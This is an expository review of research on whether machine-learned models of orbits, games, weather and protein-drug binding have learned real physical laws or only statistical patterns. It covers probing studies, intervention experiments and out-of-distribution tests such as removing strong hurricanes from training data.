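The methods give different predictions when something disturbs the system. If the sun's mass doubled just as the planet reached (1, 0), the Newtonian step would use twice the pull and give (0.940, 0.199), while the old ellipse would still give (0.980, 0.199). Records of undisturbed orbits contain no such events, so a model can predict those orbits perfectly without representing a force. Learning the ellipse is still better than learning the lettering on an X-ray, because the ellipse is a real property of the orbit and the method works for planets the model has never seen, as long as nothing interferes with them.

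### A test of how the model generalizes

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which kind of knowledge a transformer learns from orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token.

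The model predicted orbits very well. One step ahead, its mean squared error on new solar systems was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues investigated the basis of these predictions by looking at how the model learns something new. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. A physicist given a few measurements from a planet will assume that they depend on its state, meaning the masses, positions and velocities involved. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to make the same assumption.

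Their *inductive bias probe* starts with an invented quantity that depends only on the state. The researchers label a few examples with this quantity, train a copy of the model further on them (fine-tuning), and record the copy's predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many invented quantities, using a new copy each time. The probe measures whether, across all the copies, inputs in similar states receive similar predictions. It doesn't judge any single prediction as right or wrong, since several rules could fit so few labels.

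For the orbits, the researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

To test the model more directly, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict force. They first used the orbits of our solar system, giving the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law its predictions implied. On five random samples, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of an "oracle," a nearest-neighbor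 rule that received the true state, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and the search may have found no stable formula because those predictions were too erratic for any short formula to fit. Either way, the model had not generalized using Newton's law.

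The comparison with the oracle may also be unfair, because the oracle received the planet's mass, m₁, which the force formula requires but the model cannot infer from the positions. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall alike. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labeled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the model only had to account for distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does carry information about both masses. That model's implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

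In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force on it at 10 of them, but were not told that those 10 numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The sample was small, with five solar systems per model, and all three models have since been superseded. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go."

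### The same probe on a line and an Othello board

When a world has a limited number of states, the probe reduces to two simple scores. Imagine a token that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune a copy of the model on some labeled sequences. If m(x) is the copy's prediction for a sequence x, the scores rest on these two quantities, averaged over many random labelings:

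P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state)

1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in different states)

A model that gives every sequence the same answer scores perfectly on the first measure and fails the second, so both are needed to show that a model generalizes by position. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative.

A transformer that had learned to make only legal moves on this line scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running summary suits this task because only the current position matters. All the designs did worse on longer lines.

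Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello, and each predicted a legal move at least 99.2% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A copy fine-tuned without earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures, so learning to predict moves had not made the model generalize by board position.

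Training on games had still taught the model something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to report which color had more discs, the one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better on tasks like this, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task, so the probe evidently doesn't measure everything that transfers.

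The networks were also worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, which was enough for the task it was originally trained on.

This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT relies on an internal board. A network can use a full board to predict moves and still, when it learns a new task from 100 examples, rely on some other feature that is easier to adjust.

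### Which assumptions lead to a force

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the transformer had not learned Newton's law and looked for the cause in the model's design.

Liu and colleagues first blamed the 7,000 bins. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so the Earth's orbit spans about 140 of them. At the start of training every bin is an arbitrary symbol, and the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that Vafa's group had released and fitted a linear probe to the numbers representing each bin. The probe recovered the bin's true coordinate with an R² of 0.86. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the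 average. A circular orbit plotted with the recovered coordinates broke up into four blurry clouds. They argued that a network without reliable distances is unlikely to be able to compute a force that depends on distance.

In a one-dimensional version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the error the same.

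The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that feed into each later prediction until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

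The network now predicted well from a sound map, but it still relied more on ellipses than on forces. That changed when the researchers limited how many past positions it received. They trained networks with different limits and used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's parameters (width, length and orientation).

| R² of the best linear probe | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
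|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Parameters of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The Newtonian step requires only two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape. With 100 positions, the network can fit the ellipse directly. It predicted better that way, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the Keplerian one.

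The split between the two is less sharp than their names imply, since the less favored quantities still reach an R² of about 0.9. This is expected because GM equals 1 in all of these orbits, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and the ellipse it will follow. A network that represents either the force or the ellipse therefore has most of what it needs to work out the other.

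The fixed value of GM also makes the task easier than the original one. In Vafa's simulations the star's mass varied tenfold, and inferring it requires at least three positions, because the change between two successive displacements gives the acceleration. A network restricted to two positions could not have solved that version, however good its assumptions were.

Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would cope with situations far outside its training data. This is plausible. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, a model that uses the two latest positions would predict correctly again after seeing two new ones, whereas a model that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would keep mixing the old orbit with the new. But their experiments do not include such disturbances.

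The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* makes a strong claim for these design choices: "without them, it is impossible to learn" the underlying law. The choices are at least fairly general, since smooth space, tolerance of noise and dependence on the recent past would suit many physical systems, and none is specific to gravity.

Earlier work had gone further by building in much more of the physics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network computes one interaction for each pair of bodies, then applies it to one body and its exact opposite to the other, following Newton's third law. To get each body's acceleration, it adds up the interactions on that body and divides by a learned number. This is Newton's second law, F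 = ma, with the learned number as the mass. The network's only input was the bodies' relative positions, and the researchers rotated the whole system at random during training so that no direction in space was special.

That left the network to learn how the force depends on distance and on the masses. Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the part that computes the interactions, and the search picked Newton's law of gravity from more than 100 million candidate formulas. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced that part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues say the result depended on the physics they had built in. The data also helped, because moons and planets in the real solar system pull on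 one another, and those pulls reveal their masses. The mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect any others.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

The other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), disputed the measurement. It argued that the transformer had learned something about force and that fine-tuning erased it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so a test that relies on it examines a different network from the one that learned to predict orbits.

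They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network's weights. A linear probe on one of its later layers predicted the force on orbits outside the training range with a correlation of 0.91. The same kind of probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had put the information into a more usable form. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation between predicted and true force was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

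Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning and found that the deeper layers had changed most. Neurons there tracked the planet's speed and its distance from the sun less well, but still tracked mass. The researchers blame narrow data. They argue that because every example in the fine-tuning set had a star of the same mass, training did little to make the network keep a general account of gravity. This is a fair criticism of the test on our own solar system, but it does not explain the strange force formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses.

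Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were trained to simulate a supernova but predicted it badly. Probes on the frozen networks barely recovered the explosion's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so in this case the network appears to have learned about energy during the test.

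However, the force estimates that the probe read from the frozen network were off by about 25% on average, and the correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. Symbolic regression on the estimates produced seven candidate formulas. The one the researchers selected includes a 0.1/r² term, but neither mass appears in that term, and the formula adds a sine function to it. Another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. The comparison with raw coordinates also doesn't establish that training made force easier to read, because even an untrained network transforms its inputs in complicated ways that could have that effect. The Othello study included an untrained network as a control, but Internò and colleagues don't list one among their comparisons for the orbits.

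The two groups agree on what happens when this model is fine-tuned, since the correlation of 0.05 reproduces the original failure, but they disagree about what it means. Vafa and colleagues care about adaptation because foundation models are large models that people train once and then adapt to many tasks. If the network had organized its knowledge of orbits around force, a small adjustment should have been enough to make it output the force. Internò and colleagues ask what the network contained before fine-tuning. It may have held usable information about force that played no special role when it learned something new. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation was an intermediate 0.65, which fits this reading.

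Not all researchers have accepted the replies. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), published five months later, still presents the orbit result as the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. It concludes that the models themselves often fail to learn the mechanism.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Both replies rely on linear probes. Neither group tested whether changing a network's internal representation of force would change the planet's predicted motion, though an earlier study of a simpler system included this kind of test.

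In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. Each transformer received a series of positions and velocities and had to predict the next pair. Without friction, the weight's acceleration is −ω²x, where x is its displacement from the resting point and ω sets how fast it oscillates.

The researchers considered three textbook methods that the networks might have learned. A *linear multistep* method combines several earlier points. A *Taylor expansion* starts from the latest point and adds a series of corrections, each involving a higher power of the time step. The *matrix exponential* multiplies the latest position and velocity by a 2 × 2 table of numbers that gives the exact answer for a step of any length:

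x_next = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v_next = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

For small steps, the methods are hard to tell apart. If ω = 1 and a weight starts at rest at x = 1, its exact position after a step of 0.2 is 0.980, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power also gives 0.980. After a step of 3, the exact position is −0.990, but the expansion gives −3.5, far outside the weight's range of −1 to 1. The training data included steps as long as a full swing, so a network that relied on the expansion would often have been badly wrong.

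Each method has its own intermediate values, such as the four entries of the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues used linear probes to read all three sets of values from the networks. The best R² was 0.84 for the matrix exponential, 0.67 for the Taylor expansion and 0.66 for the multistep method. Alone, these results might suggest that the networks used all three methods.

The researchers then replaced the activity at one point in each network with a reconstruction built only from one method's intermediate numbers. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, which also gave errors about ten times larger. They also built reconstructions for a different time step from the one in the data. With the matrix exponential, the predictions shifted much as they should if the network were using that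 time step.

A further check explains why probes could read all three methods. The researchers created artificial activity containing only the matrix exponential's numbers, and probes for the other two methods succeeded on it about as well as they had on the real networks. The numbers in the three methods are mathematically related, so when a network computes one set, probes can partly read the others too. Force and ellipses are related in a similar way, so an R² of 0.9 for force in a network that sees 100 positions may be a by-product of the ellipse.

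Even when researchers can read a quantity clearly from a network, editing it may not change the output as intended. In a warm-up task, the networks had to infer a number w from examples of y = wx. Many of them represented w clearly, but when the researchers tried to set it to 0.5, the output changed as intended in only 4 of 25 networks. It changed partly in 5 others and did not follow the edit in 16. A failed edit may mean that the network does not use the quantity, or that it uses the quantity in a form the edit did not change. The spring results are also limited because the networks were tiny and the data had no noise. When Kantamneni and colleagues added friction, the evidence for every method became much weaker.

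The same kind of test would be possible for orbits. In the example with GM = 1, doubling the force represented inside a Newtonian network should move its next prediction from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). The same edit should have little effect in a Keplerian network, while lengthening the ellipse it represents should change the predicted path. A linear probe identifies a direction in the network's activity that correlates with force, and that direction is a candidate place to make the edit.

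Researchers have begun to intervene on larger models of physical systems, with mixed results. *Physics Steering* (2025) describes adding signals for particular physical phenomena to the activity of Walrus, a transformer trained on a wide range of physics simulations. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), this showed that a few directions in the model's activity can control such phenomena. The 2026 paper studied models trained on video, which instead spread information about motion over many dimensions and so had no compact representation of velocity to adjust.

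*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes read physics best from the middle layers of two video generators, but that disturbing earlier layers, and in one model also the late ones, had the largest effect on how objects moved. Choosing which layers to study by probe performance alone would therefore miss the layers that most affect motion.

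## Weather models under conditions they never saw

Like the planets, the atmosphere obeys known laws of motion. But it moves on many scales at once, from gusts to waves thousands of kilometers long, and nobody can measure all of it. Forecasters have traditionally simulated it with physical models, which divide the air into a grid and solve the equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. Extra formulas approximate whatever is smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud.

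### Training on reconstructed weather

Most neural weather models receive none of these equations. They learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Pangu-Weather, a much-studied neural model, learned from the years 1979 to 2017. Its input is the global state of the atmosphere, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the general scheme as

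x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, Δt is often 6 to 24 hours, and θ represents the network's parameters, which training fits to successive states in the reanalysis. For a longer forecast, the model takes its own output as its next input.

Some physics reaches the network indirectly, because a physical model helped produce the training data. People disagree about whether the network has learned how air moves or only which patterns tend to follow which. Michigan Public (2025) reported that models like Google DeepMind's "don't know anything about physics but focus instead on history." Several groups have tested this by changing a model's inputs or its training data.

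### Inserting a disturbance

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added local disturbances to Pangu-Weather and followed how they spread. In the real atmosphere, waves carry the effects of such disturbances outward at limited speeds. Training does not prevent a network from changing the weather on the other side of the world in a single step, and Hakim and Masanam expected to see this happen.

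They first needed a background that stays still. They averaged the weather of one season over many years into a smooth state x̄, unlike any single day in the training data. At every step they subtracted the change that the network N would make to that state:

x_next = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

If x equals x̄, the next state is x̄ again, so any change comes from the disturbance.

In one experiment, researchers lowered a pressure surface about 5.5 km above the North Pacific by 100 meters and left the initial wind unchanged. Outside the deep tropics, wind normally blows around such a dip rather than into it, because the Earth's rotation deflects the inflowing air. After one hour, the model produced a wind of about 5 meters per second towards the dip. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the contours. Theory predicts this kind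 of adjustment over several hours. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should. A model that only reproduced typical patterns would not easily do this, because the training data can contain few deep dips without matching winds.

The other experiments also largely matched theory. Weak, steady heating in the tropics sent waves towards both poles over 20 days, and a disturbance near the winter jet stream grew into storms with fronts. Low-pressure areas placed in the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hectopascals deep (average sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals). When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, a disturbance that had grown rapidly now decayed.

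That is the right response to an intervention on humidity, but dry air and failed storms presumably also go together in the historical record, so a learned association could have produced it. Hakim and Masanam also did not run the same experiments in a physical model, so their comparisons were qualitative. Still, all the disturbances spread outward from where they began, though the researchers had expected otherwise.

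### How tiny errors grow

Every forecast starts from slightly wrong measurements. If an error of size ε grows as εe^(λt), it reaches a harmful size E after a time

t = ln(E/ε)/λ

If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error to an eighth of its size adds six days of useful forecasts, because the error takes three doublings to return to its original size. Each further cut to an eighth adds six more days, so with good enough measurements, forecasts could reach any distance into the future.

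In the atmosphere, very small errors seem to grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less time. If the first improvement added six days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 12 days. This limit is the *butterfly effect* in its strict sense. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes how tiny errors in physical models grow quickly around convection (rising warm air, as in thunderstorms) and affect even the largest scales after about two weeks.

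Selz and Craig (2023) tested Pangu-Weather in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that errors grew at much the same rate whatever their initial size, which wrongly implies that there is no limit to prediction. For errors as large as those in today's measurements, the growth looked mostly realistic, so ordinary forecasts would not expose the problem. Selz and Craig extended the test to more models in 2026, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise.

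Hassanzadeh and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed its interpretation. They trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. A physical simulation fails at this almost at once, because friction and mixing amplify small errors explosively when time is reversed. The network's predictions of the past stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that predicted the future. This might suggest that the networks learn weather as a sequence of images, like a video that can be played in either direction.

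The researchers trace both oddities to the data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard toy system, using 8 slow variables to represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals behaved like the weather models. Networks of the same design, trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, showed error growth much like the butterfly effect and broke down when run backwards. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the first networks.

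Pangu-Weather has four separately trained versions with different time steps, which allowed a similar comparison. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for up to 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, errors grew rapidly and their growth depended on their size, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It takes 24 steps to forecast each day, so accumulated mistakes could explain part of its poor performance. It also generated small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

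The toy system is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the data left out. It suggests that a network can learn how large-scale weather evolves, including the average influence of small processes, without learning those processes. If so, a network that lacks the butterfly effect has an incomplete account of the atmosphere but may still have learned some of its dynamics.

Newer models that generate many possible forecasts still get some of the physics wrong. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four of them from one date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But the three models with no built-in equations had roughly the right amount of wind energy at each scale but lacked the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves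 physical equations for the large-scale flow, reproduced the transfer, though its small-scale errors started more than ten times too weak and stayed too weak. Because the test used only one starting date, these results may not hold for other weather.

### Removing the strongest storms

A model that has learned how cyclones work should be able to forecast a stronger one than it has ever seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural weather model. "Gray swans" are extreme events that are possible but absent from the record. The researchers made five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5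 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, sparing all strong storms | About the same |
| All moments with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%), roughly Categories 3 to 5 | Storms barely passed 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the western Pacific | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
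| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random removal is a control that rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the networks trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Even when the researchers started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards values found in that data.

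The networks' training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help them forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapor. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, although the networks could have tied what they learned to one location. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, networks trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on everything. FourCastNet had evidently learned something general about strong tropical cyclones, but it needed examples of strong ones to do so.

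Sun and colleagues also checked a physical rule that real cyclones approximately obey above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Under gradient wind balance, the faster the wind circles a storm at a given distance from its center, the more steeply a pressure surface must rise outward. At 20° latitude and 50 km from the center, a wind of 25 meters per second requires the surface to rise by 1.4 meters per kilometer, and a wind of 50 meters per second requires 5.4. A model that had learned this rule from weak storms could apply it to strong ones. But within about 200 km of the center, forecasts broke the rule whether or not the network had been trained on strong storms. The networks trained on all the data therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without following the rule there.

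The study covers one type of extreme event and one model, which is older than those now in use. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way. Some evidence supports this. According to *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026), a recent comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that current AI models underestimate the frequency and intensity of record-breaking extremes relative to physical models.

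Researchers can also search for gray swans directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until their forecasting model predicted a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The result can't be checked against an observed storm, and the removal experiments are a reason to check such storms with a physical model.

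### Forecasting skill in the 2026 hurricane season

Despite these weaknesses, AI models have outperformed physical ones on real storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official path forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, came in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so these figures come from Pacific storms and Atlantic storms weaker than hurricanes.

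A learned model also forecast Isaias better than physical models did. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours. The main European and American physical ensembles (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states) put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

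A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, so a model can predict paths well without representing what makes a storm intensify. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted paths about as well as the others, and their scores for global weather were similar. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model also predicted paths better than intensity. Its path forecasts were about as good as those of DeepMind's model, but Lowry describes its intensity forecasts as worse than a simple average of past storms.

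DeepMind's model is harder to dismiss because it also predicts intensity well. It was trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The model uses data on a 28 km grid, far coarser than specialists had thought necessary for the processes around a storm's core. Google DeepMind says it is an open research question how the model predicts intensity well from such coarse data. It may have learned how those processes depend on conditions the grid shows, or it may rely on correlations that hold for storms like those in the record.

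Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined the storms that such models produce. FGN, a DeepMind model, forecast storm position better than the European Centre's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. Its peak winds were too weak, but wind and pressure varied together much as they should. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Training scored each quantity at each place separately, so it did not directly reward this relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the relationship does not reveal the mechanism. A model could reproduce this association without representing the forces that link pressure to wind, much as someone can predict a planet's position from an ellipse without knowing about gravity.

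Forecast skill can even be a misleading measure of how well a model represents physics. The physical ensembles that missed Isaias solve the equations of motion, and the version of Pangu-Weather with the more realistic error growth made the worse forecasts. Experiments on Google DeepMind's model itself would be more informative. The company has released the model's code and weights, so other researchers can insert disturbances as Hakim and Masanam did. Removing the strongest storms from its training data would require training it again from the start. Each of Sun and colleagues' 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and those networks needed little computation by current standards.

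## Whether models of protein and drug binding learned physics or remembered poses

Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and physics determines how they fit. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds hold the drug in place, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space. A chemist can swap one part of a protein or drug for another and can often predict how the change should affect binding. Researchers have used such changes to test whether models of binding follow the physics.

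### From a sequence to a pose

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. A *co-folding model* predicts this shape together with the position of a smaller molecule bound to the protein, the ligand. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, takes in the protein's sequence, a chemical description of the ligand, and an alignment, which is a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins. Residues that change together across species often touch in the folded protein, so the alignment contains information about its shape. The model starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a structure. It outputs coordinates for every atom, along with confidence scores. Chai-1, Boltz-1, its successor Boltz-2, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom are also co-folding models.

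These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that researchers determined by experiment, often with X-rays. A ligand appears in such a structure only if it bound, so the archive has almost no examples of molecules that failed to bind. AlphaFold 3's training data end on September 30, 2021.

To score a prediction, researchers superimpose the predicted and experimental pockets and measure the distance d_i between the two positions of each of the ligand's n atoms. They then take the root-mean-square deviation:

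RMSD = √(Σ d_i² / n)

Most studies count a *pose* (the ligand's position, orientation and shape) as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental pose is below 2 ångströms (Å). *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* uses this threshold when it describes AlphaFold 3's results. For scale, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Suppose a ligand has 20 atoms, of which 16 are off by 0.5 Å and 4 by 4 Å. The RMSD is 1.84 Å, so the pose passes, although one end of the molecule is clearly in the wrong place. If a fifth atom were off by 4 Å, the RMSD would be 2.05 Å and the pose would fail.

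By this standard, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right on PoseBusters, a common benchmark, without being given the pocket's location. The best earlier method got 38%. Given the location, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%. AutoDock Vina, a *docking* program that searches for the best fit using approximate physical formulas, reached about 60%.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues in the pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP, in three ways. "Removal" used glycine, which has almost no side chain. "Packing"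 used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling rings. "Inversion" replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

They gave the altered sequences to four co-folding models and separately ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Change to CDK2 | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All found the right binding mode |
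| Removal | 42% | All kept the same binding mode |
| Packing | 0% | Two left ATP entirely in the pocket; the others shifted it but still favored the site |
| Inversion | 0% | ATP stayed in the original site |

Removal is the weakest of the three tests. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone after the side chains are gone, and it was bound nearly half the time in the simulations, so leaving it in the pocket may not be an error. Packing and inversion are stronger tests, and several of those predictions contained overlapping atoms. The models did partly respond to the changes. After inversion, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked ATP's flat ring system against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a plausible contact, although ATP should not have been in that pocket.

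Because the CDK2 structure was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a structure that none of the four models had trained on. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even in the unaltered protein. The other three models placed it correctly and barely moved it after any of the changes. These three cannot have memorized that exact structure, but the inhibitor sits in MEK1's ATP pocket, and the archive contains many similar pockets.

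The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 varied complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the experimental pose when the protein was unaltered, and 42% to 52% still matched it after the binding site was disrupted, depending on the type of change. If the two groups are comparable, the model kept between half and two-thirds of its correct poses despite changes that should have destroyed or badly weakened the site.

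Changes to the ligand also had mixed effects. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 kept it close even after the last methyl group. Chai-1 moved it out after the first, which may have been too early. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulations glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two.

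In another test, researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. One such group made little difference to any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved it.

### Predictions the models were not built to make

One referee objected, in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, that these models exist to predict structures for pairs known to bind, so it is "perhaps unsurprising" that they cannot recognize pairs that do not bind. The objection is serious because a model trained on the archive learns where a ligand sits from structures that already contain it. The altered CDK2 still shares about 96% of its residues with a familiar ATP-binding enzyme, so if ATP bound to it at all, the usual pocket would be a reasonable guess.

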